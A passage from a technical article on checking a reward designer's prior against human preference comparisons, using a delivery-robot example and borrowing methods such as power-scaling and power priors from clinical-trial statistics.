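For the robot, the simplest form of this idea is a weaker test than the direct check. After six of 20, a draw at the posterior mean of 0.54 lies 2.9 prior standard deviations below 2. This gives p = 0.004, compared with 0.00005 from the direct check, because the posterior is already shifted towards the prior. The p-value also varies with the draw, from about 0.0003 to 0.03 for draws within one posterior standard deviation of the mean. Combining p-values from many draws reduces this randomness but takes more computation. In simulations, the full method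 of Yang and colleagues effectively detected inconsistencies between groups of data.

### Strengthening the prior and watching the posterior

In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) slightly strengthen or weaken the prior, do the same to the likelihood, and see how the posterior changes. They do this by raising the density to a power α near 1. For example, α = 2 would double the precision of a normal prior, or count every comparison in the likelihood twice.

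| People choosing the faster delivery | Posterior mean | With the prior's precision doubled | With the comparisons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 1.90 | 1.94 | 1.85 |
| 13 of 20 | 1.27 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.07 |

After 17 of 20, changing the prior or the likelihood has little effect. After six of 20, each change moves the mean by about 1.4 posterior standard deviations, in opposite directions. Kallioinen and colleagues interpret sensitivity to both as a sign of conflict between the prior and the data. Sensitivity to the prior alone suggests that the data carry little information, and sensitivity to the likelihood alone is what an analyst with a vague prior hopes to see.

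Their software package, priorsense, reweights random draws from the original posterior, so it usually doesn't need to refit the model. It measures how far the posterior moves per doubling of α and flags values of 0.05 or more. For a standard normal posterior, a value of 0.05 means the mean shifts by about 0.3 standard deviations.

One of their examples resembles a common mistake in reward design. They predicted body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient the same prior, N(0, 1). The estimates looked reasonable, but priorsense flagged the wrist circumference coefficient, with a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09. Wrists vary much less than waists, so a wrist coefficient has to be larger to have the same effect. A prior that was weak for the waist coefficient was therefore too tight for the wrist coefficient. After they scaled the priors to the data,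 the wrist estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the prior sensitivity fell to zero. A designer who puts the same prior on the reward weights for speed in metres per second and noise in decibels could make the same error.

Power-scaling can mislead when the prior is very narrow. In a simulation, Kallioinen and colleagues steadily increased the conflict and found that likelihood sensitivity eventually began to fall, because the prior began to dominate the data. If the robot's designer had guessed 2 with a standard deviation of 0.01, doubling the comparisons would move the posterior mean by only 0.12 posterior standard deviations. An analyst might conclude that the feedback was uninformative, even though the direct check gives z = 5.8.

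The method also cannot detect a prior that rules out the true value of θ, for example by allowing only positive values, because a prior density of zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Kallioinen and colleagues say analysts should not keep adjusting a prior until the warnings stop. They intend the method to catch accidents such as an unsuitable default, and a prior chosen for good reasons may be worth keeping.

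### Why posterior predictive checks miss the fault

Many analysts already run a posterior predictive check, which differs from Box's check only in drawing θ from the posterior instead of the prior. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the manual for the statistics program Stan, describes the posterior check as simulating new data from the fitted model and comparing them with the original data.

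That difference hides a wrong prior, because the posterior has already moved towards the data. When 13 of 20 people choose the faster delivery, the chance that the robot's posterior would produce a count that low is 0.18, whereas the exact prior predictive p-value is 0.035. When six of 20 choose it, the chance is about 0.014, which is about 500 times the prior predictive p-value. If the company collects 200 comparisons and 60 people choose the faster delivery, the chance rises to about 0.14, which is unremarkable, while the prior predictive p-value is about 0.00000005.

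As feedback accumulates, the fitted model matches it better, so the posterior check detects less misfit. A good fit shows that some value of θ in the learner's model explains the comparisons, but the designer's belief could still have been wrong or done harm earlier. Presanis and colleagues explain that posterior predictive p-values are also conservative, because the same data are used to form the predictions and to test them.

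### How the p-value can mislead

With few comparisons, even a wrong prior can look acceptable. The designer's prior gives a 13% chance that any one person prefers the slower delivery, so a single contrary answer can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Two contrary answers out of two can (p = 0.02), so a large error may show up early. Smaller errors take longer to detect. If 65% of people really prefer the faster delivery, z is typically about 1.3 after five comparisons and 2.0 after 20, and it approaches 2.8 as the number of comparisons grows. At 20 comparisons, the exact check would flag the prior in only 58% of samples.

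With many comparisons and a narrow prior, the opposite danger is that the check rejects a prior that is only slightly wrong. Suppose the designer guesses 2 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the true value is 1.9. The predicted share choosing the faster delivery is then 88% and the true share is 87%, a difference too small to matter to a delivery company. After about 4,000 comparisons, the check would typically reject this prior. A proxy reward taken literally has a standard deviation of zero, so with enough data the check will reject it unless it is exactly right.

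Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, show the same problem in an ordinary significance test. Among 8,766 people, a test for a link between blood type and stomach disease gave a p-value of zero to four decimal places, even though the estimated proportions were within 0.012 of those expected with no link. They conclude that an analyst has to state in advance how large a difference would matter.

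A real conflict can also stop mattering once there is enough data. If 30% of 2,000 people choose the faster delivery, the p-value is about one in 70 million, but the prior hardly affects the estimate. Evans and Moshonov suggest repeating the analysis with a noninformative prior and ignoring the conflict if the conclusions barely change. For their prior centred near a 20% success rate, 437 observations are enough to guarantee that the two estimates of the rate differ by no more than five percentage points.

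A reward learner receives feedback continually and could run the check after every batch, but each additional check raises the chance of rejecting a correct prior. If the company checks the robot's prior after 20 comparisons and again after 100, a correct prior has about an 8% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05 at least once.

The p-value also depends on the rule for stopping data collection. Evans and Moshonov compare two stopping rules under a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely. If a company asks exactly 20 people and one chooses the faster delivery, the p-value is 1, because this prior makes every count equally likely. If the company keeps asking until one person chooses the faster delivery, and this takes 20 people, the p-value is 0.05. The posterior is the same in both cases. A company therefore has to simulate its actual procedure, including its stopping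 rule.

A summary of many weights can hide a conflict in one of them. Penn (2026) gives an example with two outcomes in *bayprior*, a software package for documenting priors in clinical trials. The z value is 1.68 for the response rate, which alone would give p = 0.09, and −0.16 for survival. The joint test gives p = 0.20.

The joint test dilutes a conflict in one weight more as the number of weights grows. If the robot's speed weight has z = 4.1 and 99 other weights depart from their priors by an ordinary amount, the joint p-value is about 0.14. Testing each weight separately would detect the conflict, but at a threshold of 0.05 about five of 100 correct weights would also fail. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests lowers it to 0.0005, and the speed weight would still fail. Evans and Moshonov also show how to test parts of a prior separately. In one of their examples, the data have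 a mean near 0 and the prior is centred on 50. The test of the mean gives p = 0.002 and the test of the spread gives p = 0.48, so the fault is in the prior's location.

### From one preference to a reward function

The 20 people in the robot example all compared the same kinds of delivery, so a single count summarised their answers. In practice, each comparison may involve a different pair of behaviours, A and B. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley–Terry model still has a simple sufficient statistic, which is the sum of A's features minus B's over the comparisons in which people chose A.

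The check must also hold the list of pairs fixed, because the company's choice of pairs is not evidence about the designer's prior. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) makes the general point that a check should condition on any part of the data whose distribution does not depend on the unknown quantity. So the company should simulate new answers for the same pairs. If the learner chose later pairs based on earlier answers, the simulation must reproduce that selection too.

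There is a further complication when every pair is different. Almost every pattern of answers then produces its own total, so the "summary" is as detailed as the full data set. An exact check would probably inherit the weakness that Evans and Jang found in Box's original method. A practical substitute is the best-fitting set of weights, which Nott and colleagues suggest when no simple sufficient statistic exists. With enough comparisons its error is roughly normal, and the z formula extends to several weights:

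D² = (ŵ − m₀)ᵀ (V₀ + V)⁻¹ (ŵ − m₀)

Here ŵ is the vector of best-fitting weights, m₀ is the prior mean, and V₀ and V are the covariance matrices of the prior and the estimation error. If the prior is sound, D² roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are weights. The approximation fails if some set of weights fits every answer perfectly, because the best-fitting weights are then infinite.

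A neural network has no convenient sufficient statistic, and very different parameters can produce the same reward, so it makes more sense to check its predictions. Kallioinen and colleagues recommend this for models whose parameters are hard to interpret. A company could choose a few pairs that matter, such as a fast, noisy delivery against a slow, quiet one, and test whether the prior's predicted preference agrees with people's answers. This tests only the chosen pairs and requires a distribution over reward functions, which a single proxy reward does not supply.

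Computing the posterior for thousands of simulated data sets also takes a lot of computation. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, reduce this by training neural networks to approximate the posterior for any data set. They also replace the single prior with a class of priors between a lower and an upper bound, and give a check for conflict between the class and the data. Using a class would suit a designer who can't name one standard deviation. Their methods are for models that are easy to simulate but whose likelihood is hard to compute. The Bradley–Terry likelihood is easy to compute once the reward is known, but checking a prior reward for conflict also requires many repeated fits.

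### A continuous measure

None of these methods supplies a natural dividing line between a good prior and a bad one. Penn's package reports an S-value alongside the p-value:

S = −log₂(p)

The S-value measures surprise in bits, with each extra bit equivalent to one more head in a row from a fair coin. For the robot, it is 0.4 bits after 17 of 20, 4.5 after 13 of 20 and 14.4 after 6 of 20. Penn recommends treating the S-value as a continuous measure, because trials are usually too small for a conflict check to support an accept-or-reject decision. P-values of 0.04 and 0.06 differ little on this scale, at 4.6 and 4.1 bits, but a threshold of 0.05 would lead to opposite decisions.

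The package also computes the distance in prior standard deviations, a Kullback–Leibler divergence and a measure of overlap. Penn points out that all five measures are functions of the same distance between prior and data, relative to their spreads. When all five indicate a conflict, they therefore amount to a single piece of evidence.

Despite this advice, the package labels the severity of a conflict and uses 0.05 as its default threshold. In Penn's synthetic cancer trial, 18 of 40 patients respond to treatment. A prior pooled from two experts gives p = 0.50. A deliberately sceptical prior, centred on a 20% response rate, gives p = 0.026, which the package labels a mild conflict. Penn expects this result from a prior meant as a stress test and doesn't consider it a reason to discard the prior. Penn has not yet measured how often the package's approximate checks would flag a correct prior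 over repeated trials.

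## Separating a wrong prior from noisy raters, missing features and wrong scale

A conflict test can show that the designer's prior and people's answers don't fit together, but it can't show why. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The prior reward is wrong, and people want something else.
- The raters make mistakes because they are careless or confused, or can't see what happened.
- The reward model lacks a feature that people care about, such as noise.
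- The prior ranks behaviours correctly but in the wrong units, so it predicts much more lopsided choices than people make.

The company should discount the prior if it is wrong, discount the raters if they are noisy, add a feature if one is missing, and rescale the prior if its scale is wrong. The worst mistake is to discount the raters when the prior is wrong, because that discards the evidence against the prior.

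### Noise can hide a preference but not reverse it

Researchers usually describe unreliable raters with a rationality parameter, β, which multiplies the difference in reward. For the delivery robot,

P(a person chooses the faster delivery) = σ(βθ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Setting β = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model used so far. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they choose the higher reward more and more reliably.

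Suppose the learner fixes θ at the designer's guess of 2 and adjusts only β. If 13 of 20 people choose the faster delivery, a β of about 0.31 fits the result exactly. The learner can therefore keep the prior and conclude that people care about speed as much as the designer thought but answer unreliably.

If six of 20 people choose the faster delivery, an exact fit requires β = −0.42, which would mean people tend to choose what they like less. The best nonnegative value is zero. Even this result doesn't rule out noise, because 20 people guessing at random would produce six or fewer votes for the faster delivery with probability 0.058. If the same split continues and 12 of 40 choose it, the probability of a count that low falls to about 0.008.

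Random rater error pulls choices towards an even split but not past it. A smaller majority than the prior predicts could therefore come from a wrong prior or unreliable raters. But a consistent majority for the behaviour the prior ranks lower points to a wrong prior, unless the raters share a systematic error.

A learner that estimates θ and β together can mistake a wrong prior for noisy raters. Suppose it starts with the designer's prior for θ, treats every β between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and picks the most probable pair of values. After 14 of 20 people choose the slow delivery, it picks θ = 2 and β = 0, which keeps the designer's estimate and treats all 20 answers as guesses. A real 70% preference for slow deliveries would make these answers about five times as probable as guessing would, but that isn't enough to outweigh the designer's prior. If the split continues, the most probable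 θ stays at exactly 2 until about 180 comparisons, whereas with β fixed at 1, 40 were enough to make it negative.

Methods for cleaning up noisy feedback carry a similar risk. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, discard answers that the current reward model considers too improbable. If the model gives an answer a probability below one in 1,000, they reverse it. This helps when the wrong answers are random mistakes. But if the current model were a designer's wrong prior, the same rule could remove or reverse the answers that contradict it. (RIME starts instead from a reward for exploring unfamiliar states.)

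Measuring the raters' error rate requires deciding whose judgment counts as correct. When Cheng and colleagues asked five students without robotics training to judge a simulated robot's backflips, nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written. Cheng and colleagues count these answers as errors, but some of the students may have had a different idea of a good backflip.

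### The right ranking in the wrong units

A β of 0.31 could also mean that the raters are perfectly reliable and the prior is about three times too large. Only the product βθ affects the choices, so doubling θ and halving β changes nothing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) usually leaves β out for this reason. Designers have little reason to write a proxy reward in units where a difference of 1 means log-odds of 1, so errors of scale are probably common.

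With several questions, a learner can at least tell a wrong scale from a wrong ranking. Suppose the designer makes three predictions, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the company asks 100 people about each.

| Preferred behaviour, according to the prior | Predicted log-odds | Predicted share | Observed share | Predicted share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping its distance from people over brushing past them | 3 | 95% | 74% | 72% |
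| Fast over slow | 2 | 88% | 62% | 65% |
| Quiet over loud | 1 | 73% | 58% | 58% |

The prior ranks every pair correctly, yet the joint conflict test gives p = 0.00006. Multiplying all three predictions by 0.31 removes the conflict, raising the p-value to 0.72 even if the test treats the rescaled predictions as exact. If only 38 of the 100 people had chosen the faster delivery, the best common factor would be 0.15, but the test would still give p = 0.00001 after rescaling, because multiplying by a positive factor cannot reverse a predicted preference.

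A designer can first fit one positive scale factor to the prior reward, then test for conflict in the remaining prediction errors. This requires several questions with different predictions, because with only one question the scale factor can account for any conflict that doesn't reverse the preference.

A pure error of scale does no harm if the robot acts on the prior alone, because multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It matters when the designer adds the prior to another reward or to a learned correction, because the scale then determines which term dominates. It would also matter under RIME's rule, because a reward difference of 7 gives an answer favouring the lower-reward option a probability below one in 1,000. A proxy reward on a large scale could therefore cause the learner to reverse every answer that disagreed with it.

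Comparisons alone can't distinguish a wrong scale from unreliable raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a version of this for a model that gives every response an average score and a standard deviation. Multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every comparison probability unchanged. Judging single responses against two fixed thresholds removes the ambiguity. The delivery company could do this by asking whether a delivery was acceptable and whether it was excellent.

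### Reversals that have another cause

A shared misunderstanding can make raters consistently reverse their preferences, which carelessness can't do. If the software swaps the labels on two videos, attentive people will reliably pick the wrong one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a subtler case, in which people judge a behaviour by the features they believe it has. These beliefs can be wrong even if people see the whole behaviour. For example, if everyone assumes that a slow robot is handling a parcel gently, asking more people won't expose the mistake.

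Some learners allow for reversed raters by giving each person a trust value that can be negative. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward difference by this value, so a negative value reverses that person's answers. But changing the sign of both the reward and everyone's trust value leaves all the choice probabilities the same, so the comparisons alone can't distinguish a correct prior with reversed raters from a reversed prior with correct raters.

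In their simulations, the starting reward often determined whether the learner found the correct reward direction. With three reliable raters and one who guessed, a learner that started from a reward of zero found it in all 200 runs, while one that started from a large random reward found it in 18%. When the fourth rater always answered in reverse, the success rates were 100% and 36%. The learner updates its trust in each rater according to how well their answers agree with its current reward, so a large initial reward can make reliable raters look as if they answer in reverse.

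A confident prior is also a large initial reward, so if a learner of this kind started from an inverted prior, it would probably reverse its honest raters' answers. Starting from zero avoids this but loses the benefit of the prior. It also works only while reliable raters outnumber reversed ones. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, the learner never found the correct direction. Hosseini and colleagues add that when people legitimately disagree, reversing a dissenter's answers could override a valid preference.

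A wrong model of how people compare behaviours can also make a correct reward look reversed. Knox and colleagues compare two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip, so it predicts that people will prefer the imminent crash, which hasn't yet incurred a penalty. Most people would presumably prefer the escape.

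Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge clips by how far each action falls short of the best one available. In their grid-world task, this model predicted real choices better than one based on the total reward in each clip. The two models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Showing people whole deliveries from the same starting point therefore reduces the risk of a false reversal.

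### Features the model lacks

A missing feature can look like a reversal or like noise, depending on which pairs people see. Suppose people like speed, with a weight of 2 as the designer believes, but dislike loud motors more, with a weight of −2.85. If every fast delivery is loud, people choose the faster one 30% of the time, and a learner whose only feature is speed will give it a negative weight. That weight fits the answers perfectly but will give wrong predictions for a quiet, fast robot.

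Now suppose the two deliveries are equally noisy in half of the pairs. People choose the faster one 88% of the time in those pairs and 30% of the time in the others, or 59% overall. With θ held at 2, the speed-only learner needs β = 0.18 to match that overall rate. A β that low implies very unreliable raters, but these raters are following a rule that the learner can't represent.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this effect to detect misspecification. They estimate β, which they call situational confidence, along with the reward. If β is low under every reward the robot can represent, none of those rewards explains the person's behaviour.

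Their robot learned from demonstrations and scored each path by its efficiency, distance from a table and distance from a laptop. They fixed the overall size of the three weights because the scale ambiguity would otherwise make β meaningless. The program computed a posterior probability for every combination of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. When the researchers asked them to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the probability spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

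Two further tests exposed weaknesses. In the first, which used a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the person was protecting the laptop. In the second, people had to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot did have. Its model predicted that the cup would drop to the tabletop at once, but people lowered it gradually, so single demonstrations could be inconclusive, although pooling all 12 gave the correct weights.

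The researchers also developed a faster method for a person who pushes the arm while it moves. It compares the push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is a constant that sets the penalty on effort. Pushing the cup straight down towards the table wastes little effort and gives a high β, while a sideways push that happens to lower the cup gives a low β. The robot converts β into a probability that it has the relevant feature, and learns less from the push when that probability is low.

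In a user study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its path significantly closer to the desired one than a fixed β did (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the difference was not significant (p = 0.9991). With an estimated β, people reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task as they wanted (p = 0.35). One would expect these ratings if the method prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't teach it the missing feature.

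This protection preserves a wrong prior, because at β = 0 the person's input has no effect on the posterior and the robot keeps acting on its prior. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification, which is safer when the prior is in doubt. They acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act. A flexible reward model makes detection harder still, because some reward will fit almost any small set of inputs.

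Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use low confidence as a trigger for teaching:

1. A person corrects the robot, and the robot estimates β.
2. If β is above a threshold, the robot updates its existing weights.
3. If β is below the threshold, the robot asks the person to move the arm several times from states where the missing feature is strong to states where it is weak.
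4. A neural network learns the feature from these movements, and the robot adds it to the reward with a weight of zero.
5. The robot returns to the original correction and uses it to set the new weight.

With 10 movements per feature, this produced more accurate rewards than learning from 10 full demonstrations. Twelve people with technical backgrounds also taught usable features in a simulator. But the researchers told them which features to teach, and the experiments tested the teaching more than the trigger for requesting it. If β were low because the raters were careless, the robot would ask them to teach a feature that doesn't exist.

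By 2026 this line of work had replaced the single β with a separate β for each feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations. A person may vary the distance to a laptop because it doesn't matter to them, or because they are concentrating on keeping a cup upright. The demonstrations are equally probable under both explanations, so the robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more.

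In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, new demonstrations after such an explanation raised a normalised reward score by 0.021 on average. The score fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot's current behaviour. The researchers had told everyone that all four features mattered and always named the neglected one. The study therefore shows that directing attention helps, but it doesn't test whether the robot can recognise when a person really doesn't care about a feature.

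The same team's next method, in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), discounts only part of a prior. It starts from a Gaussian prior fitted to demonstrations. It keeps that prior for features the demonstrations taught well, sets its precision to zero for features they neglected, and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. The robot then chooses the comparisons that should reduce its remaining uncertainty most. In simulation, this did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when there were few comparisons.

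A reward designer could also distrust one weight at a time, but would need a different way to find the bad ones, because a hand-written formula comes with no demonstrations whose variation could reveal neglected features. The check would also miss a demonstrator who is consistently wrong, because their behaviour would vary little.

### Questions that tell the explanations apart

The company can ask the same 20 people about the same pair again. People who guess will repeat their earlier answer about half the time. If 18 of the 20 repeat it, guessing is a poor explanation for their answers (p = 0.0002). The company should swap the left and right videos the second time, since someone who always picks the left one would otherwise look consistent.

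Asking people the same question again also separates noise from disagreement. If 13 of 20 people choose speed, all 20 could be unreliable, or 13 could firmly prefer speed and seven firmly not. In the first case, people repeat their answers about 55% of the time. In the second, they nearly always do. Lowering β or rescaling the prior would misrepresent the second group, because no single reward describes everyone in it.

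If the company suspects a missing feature, it can show people many different pairs twice. In the example with motor noise, people would give the same answer both times about 69% of the time, against 52% if the 59% majority came from unreliable raters alone. The company can then test a suspected feature by showing a fast and a slow delivery that are equally quiet. If most people now choose the fast one, the designer was right about speed and the model needs a feature for noise.

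Giving several raters the same pairs shows whether a reversal comes from one person or from nearly everyone. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, when raters' questions overlap enough, the comparisons determine the reward and each rater's trust up to a shift, a scale and a sign. Questions with obvious answers can settle the sign, which more overlap can't do. For example, nearly everyone would prefer a robot that delivers the parcel intact to one that drops it down the stairs. Someone who guesses would get at least nine of 10 such questions right only about 1% of the time, and someone whose labels are swapped would get nearly all of them wrong.

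If the raters pass, neither general carelessness nor swapped labels can easily explain a consistent preference for slow deliveries. The raters may still have paid less attention to speed than to a falling parcel, so the company should also repeat some of the disputed pairs.

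## Power priors and commensurate priors for historical controls

Even if the repeated questions confirm that people prefer slow deliveries, the company still has to decide how much weight to give the designer's belief. Statisticians make the same kind of decision when they add historical controls to a clinical trial. Several of their methods allow any weight between none and full, and most of these use the new data to help set it.

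### Why trials borrow old patients

Trials often borrow historical controls because patients are scarce. In an extreme example, the drug carglumic acid treats an enzyme deficiency that affects fewer than 10 people in the United States at any time. The FDA approved it in 2010 based on the medical records of about 20 patients and a comparison with historical controls, according to *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* (Ghadessi, Tang and colleagues, 2020). Doctors may also have ethical objections to assigning patients to a control group if a disease is deadly and has no good treatment.

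*The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) identified 45 FDA approvals between 2000 and 2019, in selected fields outside cancer, that relied on patients from outside the trial or on patients' own condition before treatment as controls. A hybrid design is more cautious because it adds historical controls to a group of randomised ones, so statisticians can compare the two groups.

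The two groups can differ because care has changed, because different kinds of patients enrol, or because researchers now define a successful outcome differently. Ghadessi and colleagues also describe stage migration. As scans become more sensitive, doctors detect milder disease, so patients classed at a given stage today are less ill on average than those classed at that stage ten years ago.

Such differences often make the new drug look better than it is. Suppose 60 of 200 historical controls responded to standard treatment (30%), but care has improved and 16 of 40 current controls respond (40%). The new drug works no better than standard treatment, so 40% of the patients who take it respond too. Pooling all the controls gives a response rate of 32%, and the new drug appears to help an extra 8% of patients. A study of childhood cancer trials, *Comparison of anticipated and actual control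 group outcomes in randomised trials*, concludes that historically controlled studies are biased in favour of the new treatment.

### Pocock's conditions

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions for acceptable historical controls. Harton, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting*, quote them in full. In brief:

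1. The historical controls received the same, precisely defined standard treatment as the randomised controls.
2. They took part in a recent clinical study with the same eligibility rules.
3. The researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way.
4. Important patient characteristics were distributed similarly.
5. The same organisation ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators.
6. There is no other reason to expect different results.

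These conditions concern how the old data arose, which a statistician can investigate before the new trial has any results. None requires the two groups to have had similar outcomes. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) say in *Summarising salient information on historical controls* that few data sets meet the conditions exactly. They replace the pass-or-fail list with questions about how the studies differ and whether a statistical adjustment could help. Of the approvals Jahanshahi and colleagues found, only 11% used controls from an earlier clinical study. Hospital records are even harder to reconcile with Pocock's list. Harton and colleagues point out that these records may capture as few as 30% of deaths.

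Pan (2026), in *Qualify-Then-Borrow*, shows why similar outcomes are not enough to justify borrowing. He simulated two historical sources with the same distribution of outcomes. One had no known fault, while the other was known to misclassify patients' outcomes in a way that nobody could correct. A method that set the weight by agreement borrowed almost equally from both. Before looking at agreement, Pan would therefore sort sources into those that are usable as they stand, those that need repair, and those that should be excluded.

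Whether a historical source can be repaired depends on what its records contain. In Pan's example, a trial measures tumour response after two cycles of treatment, while the historical source reports the best response over four. If the old records include the two-cycle assessments, a statistician can recalculate the outcome. If they contain only the final result, the statistician may have to exclude the source. A prior reward in the wrong units can also be repaired, because the company can fit a scale factor before deciding how far to trust the reward.

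### Raising old evidence to a power

Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed a simple way to discount a source that has passed such a review. The power prior raises the likelihood of the historical data, D₀, to a power a between 0 and 1:

p(θ | D₀, a) ∝ L(θ | D₀)ᵃ × p₀(θ)

p₀ is the prior held before anyone saw the historical data, and it is usually vague. The formula is Bayes' rule with old patients counting as much as new ones when a = 1, and it ignores the old data when a = 0. For values in between, each old patient counts as a fraction a of a new one, so with a = 0.2 the 200 historical controls count as about 40 patients. The estimated response rate in the example is (16 + 0.2 × 60) / (40 + 0.2 × 200), or 35%.

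With normal curves, a multiplies the precision of the old evidence:

posterior mean = (a·m₀/v₀ + m/v) / (a/v₀ + 1/v)

For the delivery robot, the prior has mean m₀ = 2, the designer's guess, and variance v₀ = 0.25. After six of 20 people choose the faster delivery, the posterior mean is 0.54 with a = 1, 0.07 with a = 0.5 and −0.60 with a = 0.1. It changes sign at a = 0.44. The full prior is worth 19 comparisons at this split, so the company has to discount it to about eight comparisons before the robot slows down.

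A fixed discount also applies when the designer is right. After 17 of 20, a = 0.1 hardly changes the estimate, but it raises the posterior standard deviation from 0.39 to 0.58, which removes most of the prior's benefit.

Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, offer a principled way to fix a. Suppose the true values in different studies scatter around a common mean with variance ω². If the historical study has n₀ observations, each with variance σ², and the common mean has a flat prior, then the power prior gives exactly the same answer as this two-level model when

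a = 1 / (1 + 2ω²n₀/σ²)

The contribution of the old data, a × n₀, can therefore never exceed σ²/(2ω²), however large the old study was. Suppose preferences for speed vary between office buildings with a standard deviation of 0.5, and σ² is 4.8, its value when 30% choose the faster delivery. Then 20 old comparisons from another building count as about six new ones, and 1,000 count as about nine. More answers from the other building reduce the noise in that building's estimate but not the difference between the buildings.

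The formula needs a value for ω², though, and a single old study contains almost no information about it.

### Learning the power from the data

An obvious next step is to treat a as unknown, give it a prior of its own and let the new data update it. This requires some care, because the power prior is only defined up to a constant and that constant depends on a. The normalised power prior divides by it:

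p(θ, a | D₀) = [L(θ | D₀)ᵃ × p₀(θ) / Z(a)] × p(a)

where Z(a) is the integral of L(θ | D₀)ᵃ × p₀(θ) over all θ.

Leaving out Z(a) can greatly distort the prior on a. Suppose 17 of 20 people in another building chose the faster delivery, and the company starts with uniform priors on a and on the share who prefer speed. Without Z(a), the company's effective prior on a is 21 times higher at a = 0 than at a = 1, before it has asked anyone in the new building. If the company writes the likelihood for the exact order of the answers instead of their count, the ratio becomes about 24,000. The order adds no information about people's preferences, but using it changes the likelihood by a factor of 1,140, and raising that factor to the power a changes the prior. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) identifies this dependence on arbitrary constants as a violation of the likelihood principle,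 the rule that proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions.

The correction requires extra computation. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) explain in *From priors to performance* that Z(a) rarely has a formula, so software estimates it at several values of a and interpolates. A faster approximation can be inaccurate when there are few samples or many parameters. For a neural-network reward model, Z(a) would be an integral over all the network's parameters, which is a strong practical reason to choose a in some other way.

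This difficulty does not arise with the robot's single weight. Given a, the estimate from the comparisons should follow a normal distribution with mean m₀ and variance v + v₀/a. With a uniform prior on a, which has mean 0.5, the posterior mean of a is 0.57 if 17 of 20 people choose the faster delivery, 0.44 if 13 do, and 0.13 if six do. In the last case, the estimate of θ, averaged over the possible values of a, is −0.56, so the robot slows down.

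The value of 0.57 is disappointing, since 17 of 20 is almost exactly what the designer predicted. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) prove in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that this limitation is general. They assume a Beta(p, q) prior for a, which is uniform when p = q = 1. If the old and new estimates are identical and the new study grows without limit, the posterior for a approaches only Beta(p + ½, q). With a uniform prior, the mean of a therefore rises from 0.5 to at most 0.6.

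They illustrate this with two trials that compared the same pair of antibiotics. The estimated log risk ratios were 0.15 and 0.16, each with a standard error of 0.06. Despite this near-perfect agreement, the posterior for *a* hardly differed from its uniform prior.

The exponent a can move much further when the old and new data conflict than when they agree, but Pawel and colleagues find that it still responds slowly. If the old estimate is three of its own standard errors from the truth, and the new data reveal the truth exactly, the posterior for a still peaks at about 0.1 rather than at 0. New data that precise settle the estimate of θ anyway, so the slow response matters most in small samples.

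With large historical data sets, the method can discount too much. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) cites simulations in which the method gave large data sets less weight than the analysts wanted. *ANPP* (2024) describes a related proof that any discrepancy drives a to zero as the data grow. This happens because the method measures a discrepancy relative to the old data's standard error. If the designer guesses 2 with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the truth is 1.9, the posterior mean of a would be about 0.12 with unlimited comparisons, even though the error is trivial.

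Pawel and colleagues suggest fixing a from outside knowledge, giving it a prior concentrated on larger values, or choosing its single best-fitting value.

### Setting the weight by agreement

The best-fitting value is the one that makes the new data most probable after averaging over θ. Statisticians call that probability the marginal likelihood. In the normal case, with d for the distance between m and m₀, the solution is

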